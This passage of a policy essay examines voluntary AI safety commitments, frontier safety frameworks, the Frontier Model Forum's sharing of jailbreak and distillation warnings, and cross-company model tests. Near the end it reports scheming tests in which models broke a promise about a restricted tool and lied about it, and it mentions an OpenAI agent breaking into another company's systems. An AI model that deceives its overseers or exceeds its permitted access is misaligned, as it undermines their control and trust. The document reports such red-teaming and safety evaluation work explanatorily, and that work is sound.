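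Individual members have more power than the coalition. Google, for example, runs an app store whose rules cover sexual deepfakes made without consent, and it can enforce them against a competitor's app. If the members agreed to cut off a rival, they could face an antitrust claim for organising a boycott. Google takes less legal risk by enforcing its published rules alone, provided it treats its own apps the same way.

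Regulators could at least demand answers. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Ofcom (2026) reported that by 15 January X had said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. However, IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported that X said the tool would stop undressing real people only in places where that is illegal. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found such images on Grok.

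Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. But it has moved slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) shows that the case was still open on 14 October, nine months after it began, with no provisional finding. By then Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had also found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age. This problem was not directly related to the Grok reports, and X fixed it as soon as Ofcom raised it.

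CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* notes that the UK Information Commissioner's Office opened a separate investigation. British law treats an AI image shared on X like any other post, but it does not cover every chatbot. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* explains that a chatbot falls outside the Online Safety Act if it interacts with only one user at a time, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. An offender could still ask such a chatbot how to groom a child. The coalition's voluntary principles cover that kind of text, so for these chatbots they cover more than the Act does.

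## The White House and Seoul commitments: a common text with thresholds set by each company

Thorn's principles deal with one kind of harm. In July 2023, nine months before the first ten companies adopted them, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made much broader promises at the White House, on subjects from biological weapons to watermarks. The White House (2023) announced eight more signatories that September, including IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI, and Apple joined in July 2024.

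### Eight promises

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies commit to:

1. "red-team" their models, meaning that staff and outsiders deliberately try to make them do harm, for example by helping with weapons or cyberattacks;
2. work toward sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
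3. protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on what each important new model can do, where it fails and how it did in safety tests;
7. give priority to research on social risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

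Protecting model weights is an easy promise, because the weights are a company's most valuable property and it would guard them anyway. Sharing information is harder, and the commitment to do it is worded more weakly. Companies must set up or join a forum that "can facilitate" the exchange of information about threats, so a company could join, share nothing, and still keep the firm part of the promise.

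The scope was also narrow. The July commitments that mention particular models cover only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. A company that stayed slightly behind the leader could release model after model without having committed to test any of them. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

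The companies intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same ground. Nobody had the job of checking in the meantime.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included most of the large American developers, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu AI from China. By February 2025, twenty companies had signed, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

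Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The framework must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how the company will keep risks below those thresholds. In the extreme case, if the company can't do so, it must not develop or deploy the model.

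The Seoul text contains no thresholds, so that last promise may be less strict than it sounds. Each company writes its own thresholds, with advice from governments where appropriate, and can base them on what a model can do, an estimate of the risk, or the safeguards already in place.

Letting each company set its own thresholds is probably why so many rivals could sign. They did not have to show each other test results or release plans, and they made no joint decision about which products were too dangerous to sell, so the antitrust risk was small. A company also does not have to publish commercially sensitive information if the harm from disclosure would be disproportionate to the benefit to society. The company makes that judgment itself, though it is supposed to give more detail to trusted bodies such as governments. The drawback of self-set thresholds is that a company can meet its commitments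 by setting a threshold so high that none of its models will reach it.

The UK government announced that 27 countries at the same summit had agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI help with biological and chemical weapons. More than two years later, leading developers still use their own thresholds.

### One danger in three frameworks

AI help with biological weapons should be the easiest danger for companies to agree on, because nobody defends it and the White House text already named it. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, and the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which Google has since revised. Each document treats chemical weapons the same way as biological ones.

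| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gets the help** | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Novices with a basic relevant background | People with few resources |
| **What they can then do** | Make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon, and use it | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Cause mass casualties much more easily |
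| **Compared with what** | For new kinds of weapon, the best AI models of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | No date |
| **Higher threshold** | The model can replace world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon | The model helps an expert create a dangerous new threat, or does all the work without people | None |

The companies are clearly worried about the same kind of person, someone who wants to kill many people but lacks the skill. They differ on how much harm counts and how to measure the help a model might give that person.

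OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and gives no number, but for new kinds of weapon it has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19. A model that helped someone poison a few hundred people might therefore meet one company's threshold but not another's.

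How risky a model appears depends on the date of the tools it is compared with. If a company uses the tools of 2021, all the help that AI has added since then counts, but if it uses whatever is available today, each new model looks nearly harmless because last month's models could do almost the same. Meta's framework of February 2025 went further by reserving its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a rival's equally dangerous model could keep Meta's own out of that category.

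The companies also promise different things once a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's policy lists what the company will do itself in one column and what it thinks the whole industry should do in another. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic promises protections, such as filters and access controls, at least as strong as those it already uses against ordinary weapons, and it will apply them to more uses of the model. It recommends that the industry be able to stop even well-funded teams, probably with security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, but it does not promise to reach that level by itself.

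### What companies did about their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed all sixteen White House signatories. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if something it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled disagreements.

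The average was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, while Apple came last with 13.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| All other signatories | 10 | 40.7% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the first signatories did better because their business practices fitted the commitments. Inflection signed in July 2023 but did not belong to the Forum, and it scored 37 per cent, below the average for the September group. The other six early signatories are the six Forum members. So the gap probably has less to do with signing early than with being a large frontier developer that already published a lot about its models.

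Companies scored worst on the security of model weights. Eleven scored zero, and none scored more than two points out of three. The paper gives the average as both 17 and 22.9 per cent, but only the lower figure is possible, because the average would have been under 21 per cent even if the other five companies had all scored two. The next lowest average was 34 per cent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. That low score is more surprising, because a company that wants people to claim a reward has good reason to advertise it.

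Information sharing shows how a vague promise can produce a good score. All sixteen companies got the point for joining a forum because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only seven got the point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

The highest score, 92 per cent for marking AI-generated content, is inflated because companies that make no image or audio models automatically got full marks, worth four of the 30 points. Among the eight companies that do make such models, the average was still 84 per cent.

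The study's main limitation is that it measures what companies published rather than what they did. The companies had promised to publish safety reports and an account of their testing procedures, but not most of the other information the study scored. A company with excellent security may keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves, and would then score zero. Another could score well by describing a programme that hardly works. The scoring also involved a lot of judgement. The two researchers initially agreed on 76 per cent of the scores, whereas two people scoring at random would have agreed on about half.

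The scores also can't be used to tell whether the White House commitments changed what companies did. Every company reported what its models could do, but these reports also serve as advertising, and most companies would surely have published them anyway. AI had no data comparable to the emissions data that King and Lenox used to test Responsible Care, and nearly every large American developer had signed, so there were few non-signatories to compare them with.

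Wang and colleagues recount that MIT Technology Review found a similar pattern when it contacted the seven original signatories after a year. Six replied, and the magazine found progress on testing and watermarks but less on sharing information. At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, four major developers had also agreed to let officials test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

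The Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company either has a published framework or doesn't. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that March, the evaluation group METR counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. Most of the twelve had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, plans to protect model weights and conditions for halting work. This is a better record than the one on information sharing, but publishing a document is the easiest part of the Seoul commitments. The count doesn't show whether a company would hold back a model that crossed its own threshold.

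### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI introduced this clause in April 2025 and attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

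Critics singled out this clause at the time (Fortune, 2025), and it may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. But OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that threshold.

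Anthropic once had a similar clause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but a note allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy. Now it starts from the other end. Anthropic sets out what the whole industry should do and adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It then lists the situations in which it will delay a model:

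- Anthropic is in the lead, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model. It will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.

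The policy does not commit Anthropic to a delay in what may be the most likely situation, a close race with at least one careless competitor, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from others, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the risk report.

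This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot keep below its thresholds. Anthropic could answer that the Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds, and that a company may consider other developers' models when it decides which risks are intolerable. The text is loose enough to allow this answer.

The argument for conditional promises is that one company's restraint may achieve very little. If a careful developer stops and the others carry on, the public faces the same danger from the others' models, and the careful developer loses its customers and perhaps its ability to do safety research on the best systems. Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, though it accepts that this has not happened yet. One of its executives told TIME that unilateral commitments made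 no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Conditional promises may also be more honest, since an unconditional promise that a company would break under pressure misleads everyone who relies on it.

A conditional promise can even help cooperation, as it did in the testing game. A developer that announces it will match careful rivals gives them a reason to be careful.

The argument against letting a company weaken its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker is that companies can keep lowering them in response to one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A and B both have safeguards worth 9 out of 10, and C releases an equally capable model with safeguards worth 4. B lowers its own to 5, and can argue that because they are still better than C's, it has added little to the danger C had already created. A does the same. Each step looks defensible, but the public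 now has three weakly protected models instead of one, and an attacker who fails with C's model can try two more. If D then releases a model with safeguards worth 2, A and B can lower theirs again.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk would prevent this if it counted all the companies' adjustments together, but it would prevent very little if each company counted only its own. The company that wants to release the model is also the one that judges the overall risk.

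The other objection is about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many close observers regard the February rewrite as a broken commitment, and some now consider all such commitments worthless. He also asks why anyone else should make this promise if Anthropic can't. I think the second point is stronger. Anthropic had always reserved the right to change its policy, but rivals who see a safety-minded company drop its promise to pause have less reason to expect restraint from each other.

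A company that makes conditional promises also needs information that its competitors keep secret. To apply its own rules, Anthropic must know how capable its rivals' unreleased models are and how well the rivals control those models. It admits that it often won't have enough information and will have to use its judgement.

Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses a threshold for automating AI research. A model can cross it if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company stated in a stock market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, judging by the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Even if the filing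 counts as having a highly capable model on the way, Anthropic has to delay only if it is clearly ahead or if all its relevant competitors are demonstrably safe, and outsiders can hardly check either condition.

When a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important facts, Anthropic must show the rest to at least one outside reviewer, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic has already tried this on a smaller scale. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Competitors learned METR's opinion without seeing the unpublished data. Anthropic could remove confidential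 facts from the review, and METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed facts.

### What changed when the promises became law

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that shows them how to comply, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta is still bound by the Act and has to show in some other way that it complies.

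The safety chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Each company still defines its own risk levels and decides which are acceptable. Unlike at Seoul, it must explain those choices to an official who can ask questions. The company sends the Commission's AI Office its full framework and a report on each model. The public gets at most a summary, which can omit commercially sensitive information. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, so regulators can read information that is kept from rivals. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

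California relies more on public disclosure. SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it significantly, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. They may remove trade secrets from the published text, but must describe the kind of information removed and keep the original for five years. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

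SB 53 sets one common standard, which is a definition of catastrophe. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, if a model contributed to it in certain ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The casualty threshold is far lower than OpenAI's, which is in the thousands. But each company still chooses the capability thresholds it uses to identify such a risk, and the law does not prohibit a clause about rivals in its framework.

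Breaking a published promise can now cost up to $1 million per violation, which is small for these companies but more than the White House could impose. The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI and Anthropic have separated their legal duties from their wider policies. OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to cover the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond them. Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents. A company may therefore be able to drop one of its more ambitious voluntary promises without violating its legal framework, as long as the framework didn't include that promise.

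## The Frontier Model Forum: exchanging warnings about threats to AI models

In the White House commitments of July 2023, companies promised to set up or join a forum where they could exchange information about threats. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum that same month, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Since March 2025, these six rivals have had an agreement for warning each other about attacks on their models and ways to get around their safeguards.

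### A small organisation run by its members

The Forum is a non-profit funded by its members' fees, and it has a policy against lobbying. Its revenue rose from $2 million in the 2024 financial year to $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Each member has one seat on the board, and most of the six representatives work in policy or public affairs.

When the Forum launched, its founders promised in *Our purpose* to set up an advisory board of people from a range of backgrounds. The Forum's *Our mission*, which describes its current governance, mentions only the members' board and the executive director, Chris Meserole. Outsiders therefore seem to have no formal say in how the Forum works, whereas GIFCT at least has an advisory committee.

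To join the Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record on safety, and intends to contribute. The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. A developer some months behind the leaders could therefore qualify.

Most of the Forum's visible output is documents. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to the end of July 2026, on subjects such as biological risk and the security of AI agents. The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, through which its four founders and several philanthropists pay for outside research. One grant went to a test of 322 questions about practical problems in virology. Rival companies can all use such a test without revealing anything about their models to each other.

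### The agreement of March 2025

The Forum spent about a year working out the agreement with its members' experts and lawyers. It had already tried the easier task of briefing members on material that other members had published. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, the Forum made sure that researchers at the other companies knew about them. It did the same with OpenAI's reports on people who abuse its models.

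The agreement covers information that members have not published. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that make a model less safe or secure. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or get into it without permission. Members can tell each other who the attackers may be, how they work and what technical traces they leave.
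- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

Warnings about a model's capabilities are the most commercially sensitive kind. A company that warns its rivals about its new model's ability to break into computers also tells them how good the model is. The Forum does not specify in its public descriptions whether members give such warnings before a model's release.

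Only members can send or receive information, and sending it is voluntary. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which recipients may use the information, including detecting attacks, testing models, repairing safeguards and safety research. For instance, a company may generate training data to close a safety gap that another member has told it about. Advertising is not on the list, so the company could not use the same warning to tell customers that the rival's model is unsafe.

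This rule is easy to apply to an advertisement but much harder to apply to what an engineer remembers. Someone who learns where a rival's model is weak may later make different choices about an ordinary product, and nobody could prove why. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it has not explained how it would detect misuse.

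The agreement's categories do not cover prices, customer lists, business plans or most everyday problems with AI, such as biased answers. The Forum kept the scope narrow so that the information would reach the teams who could act on it. The published terms do not require a company to fix its model after a warning.

### What members exchanged in the first year

In February 2026 the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members had also used the exchange to write guidance and build test data for "dual-use" prompts, questions that either a legitimate scientist or an attacker might ask. In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

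The Forum did not publish the number of warnings, name the companies that sent them, or describe any case in which a warning led to a fix. Some of this secrecy is sensible because a detailed account of a jailbreak would help attackers, but the number of warnings and the share that led to a fix would be of no use to them. Lantern publishes its totals and names companies that do not yet contribute regularly, even though its subject is at least as sensitive.

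Without the missing figures, outsiders also can't tell whether some companies are free riding. All six may contribute, or two may do nearly all the work. The Forum requires members to intend to contribute, but outsiders don't know whether it has ever enforced this requirement.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident response and incident reporting. Suppose a member discovers that someone is using its model to break into hospital computers. Incident response is the work its staff do to block the accounts, investigate and repair the safeguards, perhaps with help from outside specialists. Incident reporting is the notice the company must give a public authority if the event meets a legal definition, as California's SB 53 requires for serious safety incidents. Information sharing means telling other developers how the attacker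 works before the attacker turns to their models. Any developer can share information with the others, and can do so before anyone has done any harm.

The Forum wants to keep warnings between companies separate from reports to regulators because company lawyers would likely advise staff to send fewer warnings if each one could also create a duty to report. The Forum also argues that near misses usually belong in voluntary channels, since regulators who receive a report about every odd result may overlook the serious ones.

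This argument is reasonable, but it also suits the members, because near misses they discuss only among themselves stay hidden from the government and the public. INPO kept its plant evaluations from the public too, but the nuclear industry's insurer asked to see them. The Forum has no comparable outside reader. It says it is exploring what it could share with governments.

### How one company can warn others about a jailbreak

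If a member, A, discovers a way of phrasing requests that makes its model help with hacking, the same method may work on the other members' models. The table separates the information they need to check this from what A has good reason to keep to itself.

| | What A can tell its rivals | What A would rather keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Method** | How the trick works in general, with prompts for testing | How A's staff or software noticed it |
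| **Damage** | What kind of dangerous help the model gave | Whether A's unreleased model gives the same help |
| **Attackers** | Signs that someone is using this method | Everything else that A's monitoring looks for |
| **Repair** | What type of defence worked | The filter itself, its settings and what it still misses |

Another member, B, can run the test prompts on its own model and quickly see whether it has the same problem, without knowing how A's filters work or telling A the result. This requires much less trust than letting a rival's staff inspect a model. However, A may never learn whether the warning was useful, which gives it less reason to send another.

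B also needs to know how urgent the problem is. One jailbreak may only get a model to write a slightly better scam email, while another may unlock a wide range of expert hacking skills. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's most capable models for 18 days. Anthropic said afterwards that the episode showed the industry had no consistent way to judge jailbreaks, and it began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others (Quartz, 2026).

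The Forum has since published a version for cyberattacks, in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. It combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak adds, how wide a range of tasks it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Five members supplied statements of support, but Meta did not. The Forum is still testing whether different people give the same jailbreak similar scores. Consistent scoring is important because companies have a reason to underrate flaws in their own models and overrate flaws in their competitors' models.

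Outside researchers find many jailbreaks but have no access to the Forum's channel. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave describes the experience of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers. The companies listen, but they dispute how serious a finding is and decide alone when to fix it. A researcher who tells only one company depends on it to warn the others.

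### Why distillation is hard for one company to see

Adversarial distillation is training a new model on a rival model's answers in violation of the rival's terms. It can cost the original developer sales and make dangerous capabilities more widely available. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), prepared for a congressional hearing on 4 June, the Forum's director explained that the new model can acquire the original's capabilities without its safeguards. If the new model's developer then releases it openly, anyone can use those capabilities.

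A single request usually doesn't reveal whether someone is copying a model. The Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* points out that a copier may ask the model to explain its reasoning, criticise a solution or grade another model's answers, but students and programmers ask for the same things. Distillation also has legitimate uses. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that people largely accept distillation by researchers who are not building a commercial competitor. Changing a model's answers to make them less useful for training is not a reliable defence. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine such set-ups and found that most gave limited protection against even the simplest attacker.

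Companies therefore look for suspicious patterns across many requests. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* described a campaign of more than 13 million exchanges. Anthropic traced the campaign to the Chinese developer MiniMax using technical data about the requests and the infrastructure behind them. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, spread more than 3.4 million requests over hundreds of varied accounts, according to AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation*. Anthropic matched data from those requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

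Anthropic found these campaigns by itself, but a distiller can make detection harder by using several companies' models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it wants 12 million answers and divides the work equally among four developers, with 300 accounts at each. Each account then has to send 10,000 requests, or about 167 a day over 60 days, which might easily come from a busy programmer's software. Each developer sees only a quarter of the campaign, mixed in with its ordinary traffic. If one developer bans 100 accounts at the start, the distiller can spread their work over the other 1,100, which each need to send only about 9 per cent more.

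This is a real possibility. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling their models.

The four developers would have a better chance if they compared the indicators on the Center for a New American Security's list, such as network origins and hashed prompts. They might find that accounts at all four connect through the same servers, or that all four received the same unusual question within an hour.

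A match would still not prove distillation, because researchers who compare models send the same questions to every developer, and unrelated customers can share a network. Spreading requests across several access keys is not proof either. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), a paper on tracing such traffic to a common source, cites discussions in which programmers ask for this feature in ordinary coding tools, in one case to avoid request limits. A distiller can also avoid a match on exact hashes by rewording each prompt slightly. As with a signal in Lantern, the company that receives a warning about an account has to investigate for itself.

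Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and the Forum has published no figures on the results. Just Security reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, has since said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model while developing Kimi K3. If he is right, the exchange did not stop Moonshot from copying one of the best American models.

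### Antitrust law, rivalry and revenue

Meserole told Congress in June that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. They "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", he said, in remarks quoted by Just Security. In his written testimony, he asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said this would be especially valuable for distillation. Bloomberg's sources had described similar uncertainty in April, according to ICLE, a research centre that wants the antitrust agencies to protect such exchanges.

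Sharing warnings about distillation and agreeing on how to counter it carry different legal risks. If Google tells OpenAI that an account looks suspicious, OpenAI can investigate and decide alone whether to close it. An agreement that every member will close the account is closer to a boycott. Members might also want to give a new model only to trusted customers at first to delay copying. But a distiller could use another company's equally good model, so the restriction would work only if all the leading developers adopted it. Just Security's article warns that a court could treat such a shared restriction as an agreement to limit output, though the bill introduced in July would protect it under certain conditions.

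Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from more legal freedom. They also have commercial reasons to say little, since a company that is good at detecting distillers may see that skill as an advantage over its rivals. The members exchanged collections of jailbreaks under the same antitrust law, so the law does not prevent all cooperation.

That comparison is imperfect, though, because repairing a jailbreak does not shut anyone out of the market, whereas blocking a distiller can hold back a company that sells a cheaper model. Just Security also reports that employees of leading developers often mention their lawyers' antitrust worries in off-the-record discussions, where they have less reason to repeat an official excuse. Antitrust law probably explains much of the silence about joint countermeasures. Rivalry better explains why a company is reluctant to describe its own detection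 methods, which it would want to protect even if sharing them were plainly legal. If Congress or the antitrust agencies clarify the law and members still share little, the case for rivalry as the explanation will be much stronger.

Money also helps explain why the companies cooperated on distillation. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* presented the exchange as a defence of their commercial edge against Chinese rivals that were eroding their pricing power. American officials put the lost profits at billions of dollars a year, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026). All three companies would have wanted to stop the copying even if it had posed no danger to the public. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that they would work together on a safety measure that costs them sales.

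The same financial interest makes the antitrust problem harder. Customers benefit from cheap models, and an enforcer may reasonably ask whether the largest American developers are protecting the public or their prices. Blocking a distiller can do both, so an enforcer could still have concerns even if members follow the Forum's rule to use information only for safety and security.

Companies can avoid some of the legal risk by publishing what they know. Anthropic said it hoped its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) would help other developers recognise similar abuse on their services. A public report reaches companies of every size and gives no competitor special treatment. But attackers can read it too, so it is poorly suited to sharing details that would help detect an attack still in progress.

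### Companies outside the Forum

SpaceX's AI business, which makes Grok, does not belong to the Forum, and neither do any start-ups or smaller developers, so they receive no warnings through the agreement. Small companies would probably benefit most from them, because they have fewer people to search for attacks and less money for lawyers who could approve a private exchange with a competitor.

Their absence also affects the members. If the six companies all fix a jailbreak, an attacker can still try it on a model whose developer never heard about it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found that Grok 4.5 had much weaker safeguards than the best models it tested. Membership might not have changed that, since a company still has to act on the warnings it gets. But the Forum requires members to have a good safety record, which protects them from careless handling of their information,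 and perhaps from damage to their reputation, but could exclude the developers whose users can do the most harm with a known jailbreak.

Distillers can also switch to a comparable model from a company outside the Forum. Members could warn that company about suspicious accounts without sharing everything else they exchange, much as Lantern lets a company restrict a signal to particular recipients. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing with outsiders, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this.

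In July 2026, after an OpenAI agent had broken into another company's systems, more than 30 other companies joined a separate group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, led by the chipmaker Nvidia. Uko (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* that the leading developers of closed models had stayed out. A warning shared only within the Forum or only within the Alliance may therefore not reach companies that need it.

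## Letting rivals use a model: the OpenAI and Anthropic tests and Project Glasswing

An AI company can use the Frontier Model Forum to warn others about problems it has already found. It can also let a competitor use its model to look for problems. The competitor sends requests and reads the answers, while the owner keeps the weights, training data and code private. OpenAI and Anthropic did this for each other in the summer of 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic let Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others use a model that it considered too dangerous to sell to the public.

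### The tests of 2025

OpenAI (2025) ran its internal safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic ran its own tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. It left out o3-pro because that model was "not compatible with the API that our tooling best supports" (quoted in VentureBeat). An API is the interface software uses to send requests to a model.

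OpenAI used Anthropic's public API, so it saw little that a paying customer could not see. The main exception was that each company relaxed some safeguards that were outside the model and would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI did not list them.

| OpenAI's test | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeping a secret** | Hid a password in the model's instructions and tried to extract it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got a perfect score |
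| **Jailbreaks** | Disguised 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways each | Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini |
| **Facts without web search** | Asked about people and events | Claude refused up to 70 per cent of questions; o3 answered more and made more errors |
| **Scheming** | Ran 13 staged conflicts 100 times each | Almost no difference between the two companies |

In one of the scheming scenarios, a supervisor gives the model access to a restricted tool if it promises not to use it. OpenAI checked whether the model broke the promise and whether it later lied about doing so. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning enabled schemed more.

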